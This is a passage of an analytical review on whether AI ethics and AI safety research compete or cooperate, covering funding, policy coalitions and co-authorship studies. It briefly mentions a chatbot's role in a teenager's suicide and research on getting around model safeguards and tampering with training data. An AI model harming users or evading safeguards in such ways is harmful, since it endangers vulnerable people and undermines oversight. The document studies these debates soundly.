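In 2018 Krakovna considered whether the two sets of concerns compete for media coverage, funding and talent, and conceded the most about media coverage. Most articles on advanced AI were alarmist, Krakovna argued, and had led researchers to dismiss the real arguments. Krakovna would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence and give nearly all the space to present systems. That would settle the competition for coverage in favor of near-term concerns, but it was no longer realistic after the letters of 2023.

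Häggström cites an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who compared several indicators before and after the publicity of spring 2023. In Häggström's view, they point clearly to a substantial increase in attention and resources for AI ethics during the rest of that year. Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright rose, though searches for autonomous weapons fell. Prominent critics such as Whittaker and the linguist Emily Bender gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

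Much of this could be due to ChatGPT, which made people more interested in everything about AI. Grunewald tried to account for this with a statistical model and found that interest in existential risk had no clear effect on interest in most other subjects. It was linked to somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. These results depend on the assumption that no other hidden factor affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely to be true. Searches are also only indirect evidence about coverage, because they measure what readers looked for rather than what editors printed.

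Krakovna argued that funding for the two sets of concerns came from "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". Most of the money for research on advanced AI came from donors particularly interested in it, such as the Open Philanthropy Project and Elon Musk. Without that research, they would probably not have funded work on bias instead. Some funding from the long-term side even supported near-term work, since the Future of Life Institute's first grant programme included studies of AI's economic and legal effects.

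Grants from 2023 fit this account. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the industry, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. But foundations can take many months to decide on grants, so these figures are stronger evidence against a sudden collapse in funding than against a slow decline.

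Funding for AI safety research has grown too. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The two totals cover different periods and kinds of work, so they can't show which field is better off. They also can't show that alignment drew money away from fairness, because the donor might not have spent that money on fairness otherwise.

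Krakovna's argument is weaker for public money. Loi and colleagues mention the Alignment Project in the UK, which has support from governments as well as companies and philanthropists. A government isn't committed to funding alignment in particular, and could have spent its share on inspecting the software used in welfare offices. As for talent, Krakovna judged in 2018 that few researchers had left other work for AI safety, but the field was very small then.

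### Lawmakers' time

Lawmakers' time is the resource most likely to be fixed, and nobody has run an experiment on it. The evidence consists of cases.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the first big American AI policy after the pause letter, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangers from the most advanced models. The Bletchley summit a few days later was less balanced. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects connected to catastrophe, and the fourth with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that an international meeting should focus on global dangers and that other bodies were already dealing with bias. The House of Lords pushed back, warning that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

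Arvind Narayanan, who argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society slowly, used to believe the distraction argument and has said publicly that he was wrong. In remarks quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, he distinguishes between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that lobby governments, and thinks events have supported neither claim. He thinks the ethics and safety coalitions have often benefited from each other since the Biden order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. His view carries some weight because he doesn't side with people who expect an AI takeover.

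The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the UK institute and the international report, which both dropped bias as a topic. The report is closer to what critics feared, because it covers only the most advanced AI. The institute turned partly to ordinary crime, and fear of extinction doesn't explain that change. Even if long-term risks have distracted lawmakers in the American states, they still legislate mostly on present harms.

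As evidence of influence, Loi and colleagues note that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about advanced AI had access to an important office. Showing that this distracted the senators would require comparing what they discussed with what they would have discussed otherwise.

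### Baum's societalists and intellectualists

Even if the two sides compete for some things, they could work together on others. Baum wanted to replace the division between presentists and futurists with one between "societalists", who think people should develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who think people should develop it for its own sake. Crawford and Bostrom would then both be societalists. Societalists would still disagree about which effects matter most, as people do in ordinary politics, but they could do three things together.

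Advocates of both sets of concerns could try to make concern for society normal among AI researchers. Baum would start with present issues such as discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, because researchers don't have to believe in speculative machines to care about them. Some of these researchers might then start thinking about future generations. The norm could also outlast today's technology and already be in place when more advanced AI arrives.

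Advocates on both sides could do technical research that is useful for any AI. Baum's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others on how to prevent AI systems from causing unintended harm. The paper took its examples from near-term AI, but Amodei thought the problems applied equally to long-term AI, and said that people from both factions had praised it.

Advocates of both sets of concerns could also improve policy. Officials and legal scholars would have to learn how the technology works to develop laws on present AI, and this expertise would still be useful later. Baum also favoured lasting institutions and broadly worded rules that new technology wouldn't make obsolete.

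These suggestions are sensible, but the new division between the factions doesn't fit today's disputes. Many of the people who now oppose both AI ethics and AI safety are what Häggström calls accelerationists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who believe that AI will do enormous good and that excessive regulation is the main threat to it. They want AI to benefit society, so Baum's definition counts them as societalists rather than as scientists indifferent to society. This puts Andreessen in the same group as Crawford and Bostrom, although the three can't agree on much.

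Any two of the three camps could unite against the third. Häggström would like ethics and safety to join against accelerationism, since both want caution. But in a public debate in June 2023, Melanie Mitchell, a critic of existential-risk claims, teamed up with the accelerationist Yann LeCun against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. The philosopher Émile Torres groups safety with accelerationism, because both grew out of the same futurist movements and, in Torres's view, both ultimately want superintelligence. Häggström grants that this description fits the heads of leading AI companies, who endorse safety while racing ahead. The ethics and safety camps disagree about whether extinction is a serious risk, but they could still agree that companies should test a model before selling it.

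### Agreement on policy without agreement on reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed that the two sides cooperate on particular policies and set aside their deeper disagreements. The idea comes from constitutional law, where people who accept the same decision for different reasons have what is called an incompletely theorized agreement. Governments with very different philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way.

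Stix and Maas set two conditions. The underlying disagreement must look intractable, either because nobody is likely to settle it soon or because there is too little time to argue it through. There must also be an urgent need to act on some practical problem that both sides share. They suggested four areas where both conditions might hold:

- *Norms for publishing research.* One side worries about scams and the abuse of vulnerable people, the other about the open release of very advanced systems. Both could ask researchers to consider misuse before they publish.
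- *Military AI.* Activists, lawyers and groups such as the Future of Life Institute had already worked together on this for years.
- *Public debate.* Disinformation harms voters now, and a society that can't agree on facts will be worse at dealing with later dangers.
- *Freedom from manipulation and surveillance.* Limits on these tools protect people's privacy today, and might also prevent a future government from fixing its values in place for good.

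Agreement would let experts present lawmakers with joint proposals instead of competing ones. To argue that this matters, Stix and Maas compare three earlier technologies. In 2003, a public quarrel between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced their field to a caricature and, Stix and Maas suggest, wasted a chance to influence policy. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on standards for experiments with recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-missile defences kept to a common position and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. However, three hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, and the United States and the Soviet Union had their own reasons to sign a treaty.

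Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement could break down as AI changes, because nobody has worked out its limits. It could also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. They most want to avoid agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI", which would hide the dispute and commit nobody to anything. A certification scheme with named safety tests would be much better.

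### Joint campaigns since 2023

The EU's AI Act is probably the best example of the sort of agreement they had in mind. Friedrich recounts that a group of members of the European Parliament responded to the pause letter with their own letter, which was sceptical of the warnings about existential risk but may have helped to speed up the Act. Friedrich thinks the Act expresses a principle that both camps accept, that developers should provide evidence that they have taken reasonable care. People can support this without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, because someone who thinks one extremely unlikely should expect developers to have no trouble showing that.

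In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. It gave reasons ranging from the loss of jobs and civil liberties to extinction. The signatories, who presumably signed for different reasons, included the AI scientists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

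The statement meets Stix and Maas's standard because it makes a specific demand that people can support for different reasons. But its best-known signatories were not specialists in fairness or discrimination, and a ban on superintelligence would not help someone whom today's software has treated unfairly. The statement is better evidence that the left and right can unite against superintelligence than that AI ethics and AI safety can cooperate.

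The institute is also addressing a present harm, dangerous companion apps. In March 2026 it announced that Florida's governor had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI, with a focus on these apps.

Trippenbach and colleagues want more campaigns of this kind. They argue that public anger about a specific tragedy, such as a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. The same measures could later help prevent catastrophes. They compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. They admit that a campaign could achieve only age limits for chatbots.

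People who work on present harms might reasonably feel used by such a campaign. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) warns that one community can invoke another's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing its own methods or priorities. One way to test for this would be to see whether the campaigners still supported help for teenagers when it did nothing to reduce the risk of a takeover.

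The two sides cannot agree on everything. *We are fighting a shared battle* argues for a broad coalition because existential and other harms call for broadly similar actions. A reader of Friedrich's post found this kind of argument too convenient. Some people worried about extinction have wanted only a few companies to build advanced AI, to reduce racing, but this would concentrate power, which is one of the present harms that critics object to. Friedrich answered that competition law and taxes could deal with the concentration. Even if they could, a coalition for audits would probably split if it had to decide how many companies may build advanced AI.

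### The objections of Bender and AlgorithmWatch

Krakovna described people who care about the safety of current and future systems as "natural allies". Bender rejects the idea that the two groups belong together. In an essay that OODA Loop republished, Bender objects to journalists who write about a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics, and considers the framing ahistorical because it implies that the two were once united. Bender contrasts fears based on "fantasies" of all-powerful AI with efforts to expose actual harm.

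Bender is largely right about the history. Baum's account shows that the futurists and presentists started from different questions and were never a united movement that later split. But this history doesn't prevent them from wanting the same law.

The word "fantasies" is a greater obstacle. Stix and Maas ask people to set aside a disagreement that nobody can settle soon, but Bender seems to regard this one as settled. For someone with that view, signing a joint letter does harm because it makes a false alarm look respectable. Stix and Maas acknowledge that others may dispute their judgment about which disagreements are intractable, but they have no argument that would persuade such a person to cooperate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two fields share research problems, but they don't insist on cooperation either, and they note that merging the communities could deprive both of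 useful independence.

AlgorithmWatch objects to how longtermists set priorities. Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously, and accept that work on accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. They think this becomes impossible when longtermists multiply small probabilities by the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Rights and dignity have no place in that calculation, so the two approaches conflict: "one framework is designed to override the other".

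The arithmetic supports part of this. If a trillion people might live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today. Almost no present harm could compete with that. Anyone who ranks problems only by expected lives saved will care about biased software only as far as it affects the chance of extinction.

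But many people who fear an AI catastrophe don't reason like this, and don't need to, since the expected deaths among people now alive can justify their concern. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but has become less keen to use it in public. He thinks it is roundabout and may lead people to believe the danger isn't urgent.

Even a strict longtermist could have reasons to protect rights. Loi and colleagues describe how human rights violations could weaken democracy, after which governments fail to cooperate and societies become unable to deal with threats to their existence. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. A longtermist who agreed would want to spend money on preventing it. That wouldn't satisfy AlgorithmWatch, though, because people would have rights only as long as those rights were useful.

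Despite this disagreement, Stix and Maas's proposal can work for laws. AlgorithmWatch could support compulsory audits because they protect people's rights, and a longtermist could support them because they might reveal a dangerous model. The proposal is much less helpful to a foundation dividing a fixed budget between audits of welfare software and alignment research, because the two sides would have to agree on which matters more.

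## Have the new labels brought the two literatures closer?

AI ethics and AI safety researchers are more likely to find common policies if they read each other's work, and Prunkl and Whittlestone hoped in 2020 that clearer terms would help. Two large studies have since found a wide gap between the two literatures. Neither study shows whether new terms have narrowed the gap, because neither tracked which terms researchers used or compared the gap before and after the terms changed.

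### Changes in vocabulary since 2020

Writers now usually call the two camps AI ethics and AI safety. These names don't depend on when a harm will arrive, but they also don't indicate how likely or severe a risk is.

Some researchers have begun to rate likelihood and severity separately. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts rate the severity and likelihood of risks in their own fields. It then asked which three kinds of risk worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The five most common answers included disinformation, a standard near-term issue, and dangerous AI capabilities, which people more often call a long-term one.

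Researchers still use the old labels. Stix and Maas used them in 2021 for the two sides they hoped to bring together, and Sætra and Danaher put "short- vs. long-term" in a title in 2023. In 2026 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wrote that the division between ethics and safety often stands in for a tension between "present-day harms" and "long-term risks". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws the same contrast in different words when it weighs "immediate versus distant harms".

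The term "long-term" is still ambiguous, too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* refers to the "long-term cumulative impacts" of AI on education and employment, meaning effects that build up over time. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) called the problem of giving AI the right values the most important "long-term research topic", by which they may mean only that it will take a long time to solve.

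There seems to be no published count of how often researchers have used "near-term" and "long-term" each year, so it is unclear how far the terms have declined. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) did a similar search, looking for words related to ethics in the titles of papers at leading conferences, but its list of words included no labels for time.

An organisation can put two subjects under one heading without doing much to combine them. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety" by July 2025, but only seven of them used the word "ethics" in the text. The paper also counted words on OpenAI's website. "Risk" appeared 386 times in 2024, while "ethics" appeared seven times, its highest yearly total. These totals are less useful because they depend partly on how much OpenAI published, and both findings cover only one company.

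### How much does "AI safety" cover?

According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), researchers don't agree on which topics belong under the newer label "AI safety" either. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* calls safety a "boundary object", an idea that groups can share but understand differently. President Biden's executive order, for example, used the word for everything from civil rights to biological security.

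In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined the common belief that AI safety is mainly about preventing extinction. They searched two academic databases for work on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidate papers, none later than November 1, 2023.

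The most common subject in the papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed was "noise and outliers", such as mislabelled training data or damaged images that make a program fail. The least common of their eight categories was "undesirable behavior", which included the papers on existential risk. They concluded that dividing the field into concrete near-term problems and long-term existential ones may oversimplify it. For instance, research on how to make a system accept correction is relevant to both.

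The search terms partly explain this result. A search for "robust" returns many papers on noisy data, some by researchers who may never have thought of themselves as part of AI safety. The review also excluded LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where people worried about advanced AI do much of their debating. It therefore shows that much ordinary engineering fits a broad definition of AI safety, but it is weaker evidence of what interests the AI safety camp.

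Kasirzadeh has a practical reason to prefer the broad definition. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, she argues that equating safety with preventing extinction sidelines engineers who are already repairing unreliable systems. These engineers might have much in common with fairness researchers, whatever their views on superintelligence.

### Who writes papers with whom?

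Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the gap by looking at co-authors. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Papers that matched only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics. These two groups were almost the same size, and 9.5% of papers were mixed.

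Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking those who had written a paper together. Homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1%. Of the authors who had written only pure papers, about 55% were in safety and 45% in ethics. If researchers in these proportions had chosen coauthors without regard to field, homophily would have been about 50% (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505). The observed figure is well above that baseline, so the fields are clearly separate on this measure.

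The method also makes the separation look greater than it is, because it classifies authors by their papers, including joint ones. Suppose Ana has written one safety paper and Ben one ethics paper, and they then write a safety paper together. Ana's record is now all safety and Ben's is half safety, so the collaboration has made them look more alike.

By the same logic, an author with a pure safety record can't be linked to one with a pure ethics record, because their joint paper would have to be both purely about safety and purely about ethics. The cross-field links must therefore involve people with mixed records whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side. In the network, 51% of authors had mixed records, so many researchers seem to work on both subjects at some point, although single papers seldom combine them.

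The network also shows how many steps separate two researchers. A co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two.

| Pairs connected within | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that 16.9% of pairs of one ethics and one safety researcher are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are assigned at random. But within five steps, ethics researchers are more often connected to safety researchers than to each other. Some of the apparent distance between the fields therefore comes from looser connections within AI ethics.

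The benchmark of 21.5% may also be too high. If field made no difference, a cross-field pair would be as likely to be connected as the average pair. Averaging the three columns, weighted by the relative sizes of the pure groups, gives about 18.5%, which suggests a gap of less than two percentage points instead of nearly five. Random labelling may have produced a higher figure because it included authors with mixed records, who probably have more co-authors.

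Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, compared with 86.4% when the labels are randomly assigned. In most sciences a few people have many co-authors, and the division between ethics and safety adds only 1.7 percentage points. After removing the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths that ran through the top 1% fell from 58% to zero. Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign of extreme fragility, but the share also fell to zero in both of their randomised networks.

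The keyword lists are another weak point. In a test on 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the safety list caught 91% of the safety papers but also accepted 41% of the papers that didn't belong. The ethics list caught 80% of the ethics papers and accepted 56% of those that didn't belong. The language model removed most of these errors, and when two people checked 120 of its decisions, they agreed with 109 and 113 of them. However, the model was used only to filter papers for relevance. The lists still determined whether a paper counted as safety, ethics or mixed, and the safety list includes words as general as "testing" and "validation". A fairness paper that mentioned validation could therefore count as mixed, and a paper that dealt with both subjects but used the vocabulary of only one could count as purely safety or purely ethics.

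Roytburg and Miller left out preprints (papers posted online before or instead of formal review) because they wanted reviewed work and didn't want to count papers twice. But much AI safety research appears as preprints or blog posts, so the study covers it less well than AI ethics. The study also has no yearly figures for separation, so its totals can't show whether the gap narrowed or widened between 2020 and 2025.

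### Four ways to treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study looked at how AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. Of the 3,555 papers it collected up to July 2025, 1,775 came from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. The other 1,780 were safety papers, including preprints from a list of 35 organisations and individual researchers, so the study covers work that Roytburg and Miller missed.

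In a revised version of the study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost language model from OpenAI, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions. Integration is how far it combines the concerns of both. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, which gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
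|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Overall, 95.4% of papers were disengaged. Radical confrontation, in which a paper rejects the other field's whole approach, was more than four times as common in ethics as in safety. This agrees with Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to be quiet came mostly from AI ethics. But only 26 ethics papers and six safety papers were radically confrontational, far too few to characterise either field.

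"Disengagement" also sounds more hostile than what the study measured. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the study applies the label to any paper that scores low on both scales. An engineer who writes about blurred images and never mentions AI ethics has probably not refused to engage with it. In most fields, few papers discuss how the field relates to its neighbours, and the study doesn't compare another pair of fields, so it's unclear whether 95.4% is unusual.

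The scores are uncertain as well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers and measured their agreement with the model by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is weak. They then read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where they found them persuasive, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of the changes were surely right, but the revised scores are not an independent check on the model.

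The papers they checked included a random sample of only 100 that the model had classified as disengaged. If the model missed bridging in 1% of the roughly 3,370 disengaged papers, there would be about 34 bridging papers beyond the 59 it found. Nearly all papers would still be disengaged, but comparisons between the rarer modes might no longer hold.

### Shared subjects and different questions

Researchers in one field can ignore the other and still work on its problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven risks that researchers in both fields study, usually with different interests.

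| Shared risk | Main interest in AI ethics | Main interest in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque systems | Explaining automated decisions | Understanding and controlling how a model works inside |
| Badly specified systems | Misunderstandings between people and AI | Errors in a system's requirements or design |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Fair outcomes | Poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable abilities |
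| Weak governance | Liability and accountability | Technical reliability |
| Undisclosed training data | Copyright and illegal content | What a model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Changes in data over time | Loss of fairness | Loss of performance |
| Malicious use | Unethical commands and, more recently, ways around safeguards | Ways around safeguards, and tampering with training data |

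They also found common ground in remedies, including ways to teach AI systems human values, protect them from attack, explain their decisions and improve how people work with them. Other subjects remain almost exclusive to one side. For example, only the ethics papers used terms for racial disparity, and only the safety papers used terms for catastrophic risk.

The two fields overlap mostly in discussions of which values AI should serve, and hardly at all in engineering. About 31% of bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with protection against adversarial attacks, a subject of 20% of disengaged papers.

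Closer cooperation on engineering could help, because a safeguard designed for one purpose can cause harm elsewhere. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can make a model treat marginalised groups worse. They recommend studying how the two fields' safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict. Researchers could do this without agreeing about extinction risk or settling on a common name.

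The only evidence of change over time is in the supplement to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study, and it suggests that the two literatures are getting closer. They used a program that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and compared the two literatures for each year. The lists became more alike, mainly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper.

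Similarity between papers is not strong evidence that the two literatures have moved closer. The researchers point out that AI writing tools may be making all scientific papers sound alike. Both fields also now study language models, so two papers can look similar because they study the same product. A comparison with an unrelated part of computer science would help isolate the effect of writing tools, which should appear there too.

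### What researchers say about the divide

Papers can't show why people choose their collaborators. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. It recruited most of them through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which tries to bring the two camps together. Of the researchers surveyed, 77 identified with more than one area of research. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the others.

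The survey's respondents separately rated how imminent and how risky several scenarios were. On average, they considered biased decisions both imminent and high-risk, the loss of human skills imminent but less risky, and human extinction high-risk but less imminent. Technical, social and governance researchers mostly agreed, but governance researchers thought the dangers were more imminent.

This is roughly what Prunkl and Whittlestone would have hoped for, since people who rated timing and risk separately did not disagree much about either. But no other group rated the same scenarios as "near-term" or "long-term", so the survey can't show that separating the questions produced the agreement. The respondents were also attending a conference on both safety and ethics, so they may have had less to disagree about. And "risk level" combined likelihood with severity, so someone who thought a scenario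 was likely but mild could have given it the same rating as someone who thought it was unlikely but severe.

Technical researchers and researchers who study AI's social effects disagreed more clearly about evidence. The technical researchers saw less advantage in studies with human subjects over automated tests. One participant said people in the two camps used different methods but "the mental structure is the same". If that is right, the main obstacle is the difference in methods, and a better word for the timing of a risk would not remove it.

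Putting both "safe" and "ethical" in an organisation's name had brought people from the two fields to the same conference. Participants liked sharing a conference but were not impressed by the results. One said the attempts to bridge the fields "didn't quite work this year", and another said "the safety groups have money and presence".

### The three predicted benefits

Prunkl and Whittlestone expected clearer terms to increase collaboration and reduce hostility, make research agendas more coherent, and reveal neglected topics.

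The studies show little collaboration, but they don't show whether it has increased. Hostility is rare in the papers, with 32 cases of radical confrontation among more than 3,500. This could mean that researchers feel little hostility, or that they express it in interviews and on social media instead. Nobody made the same measurement before 2020, so neither explanation shows that relations have improved.

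There are some signs of more coherent agendas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that authors use terms differently and defines how it uses them. It also puts methods for studying "present harmful impacts" and forecasting "future risks" in one research area. That is good practice by Prunkl and Whittlestone's standards, but it is one document, and researchers still don't agree on what AI safety includes.

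The prediction about neglected topics has held up best. Since 2020, Kasirzadeh's work on accumulative risk and Kulveit and colleagues' work on gradual disempowerment have covered topics close to the neglected part of Prunkl and Whittlestone's map. But even without the map, the spread of language models gave researchers an obvious reason to ask what lasting effects AI might have.

In 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found another neglected topic. Only six papers in the three rarer modes considered whether many AI systems could be dangerous together even if each was safe alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this while sorting papers into AI ethics and AI safety, so this division does not prevent people from finding gaps.

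### Money, conferences, disciplines and language models

Present evidence does not show that the new labels have brought the two literatures closer. The literatures may have become more similar, but a shared interest in language models explains this better than the change of terms. When a fairness researcher and a safety researcher both study how ChatGPT responds to dangerous or offensive requests, their abstracts will share many words even if neither has heard of the other.

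Money is probably one of several other causes that keep the fields apart. One participant in the expert interviews said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had to abandon a study with human subjects that would have cost $300,000. A funder that wants many results quickly has a reason to prefer computational work, which is more common in AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funding as an open question.

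Conferences also matter. Roytburg and Miller observe that even IASEAI's call for papers tended to put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks. The effect is hard to measure because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define ethics papers as those published at two conferences. If such a paper ignores AI safety, the reason could be its author's views or the reviewers' tastes.

Differences in academic training are a third possible cause of the separation. An engineer and a sociologist might find it hard to write a paper together on any subject, and would have in 2016 as well. The names of the camps could even result from the separation, because people who already had their own conferences, methods and funders needed something to call themselves.

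Words could still have some effect through these other causes. *Studying People to Study AI* argues that grants advertised in the language of technical safety discourage people from proposing studies with human participants. One technical researcher suggested that safety researchers might find research on human-computer interaction more appealing if it used different terms and motivations. Both ideas are plausible, and a funder could test them.

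### How to test the effect of words

Suppose a foundation offers grants for joint projects and sends the call to 2,000 researchers, half from each field. A random half receive a version that invites work connecting "AI ethics and AI safety". The other half receive a version that describes the same topics by how advanced the AI is, when the harm might begin, how certain it is and how severe. The money, deadline and rules are the same in both versions. The foundation then counts how many people in each group apply with a partner from the other field.

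If 5% would do so with the first wording and 8% with the second, a trial of this size would have slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller effect would require more people. Colleagues might compare letters, so they would have to receive the same version, which would make the test less sensitive.

The foundation could test the effect of money at the same time by offering a random half of each group a small grant to find and meet a partner. If the grant doubled the number of joint applications and the wording made no difference, the obstacle was probably time and money. If the wording mattered only for people who also received the grant, better terms would help once people had the money to look for a partner.

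A trial like this can't show what happened after 2020, because vocabulary may take years to affect whom people know and what they read. To find out, researchers would need a yearly record of both literatures from about 2015, including preprints and forum posts. They would classify each author by the work they did before collaborating, to avoid the problem with Ana and Ben, and note each paper's terms, funder, conference, discipline and subject.

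Researchers could compare papers about language models with papers about other kinds of AI. If the papers about language models had become more alike and the others had not, the common subject would be the likely cause. Researchers could also check whether collaboration increased after a conference merged its tracks or a funder reworded its grants, compared with conferences and funders that changed nothing. Some doubt would remain, because organisations that change their wording often change other things too.
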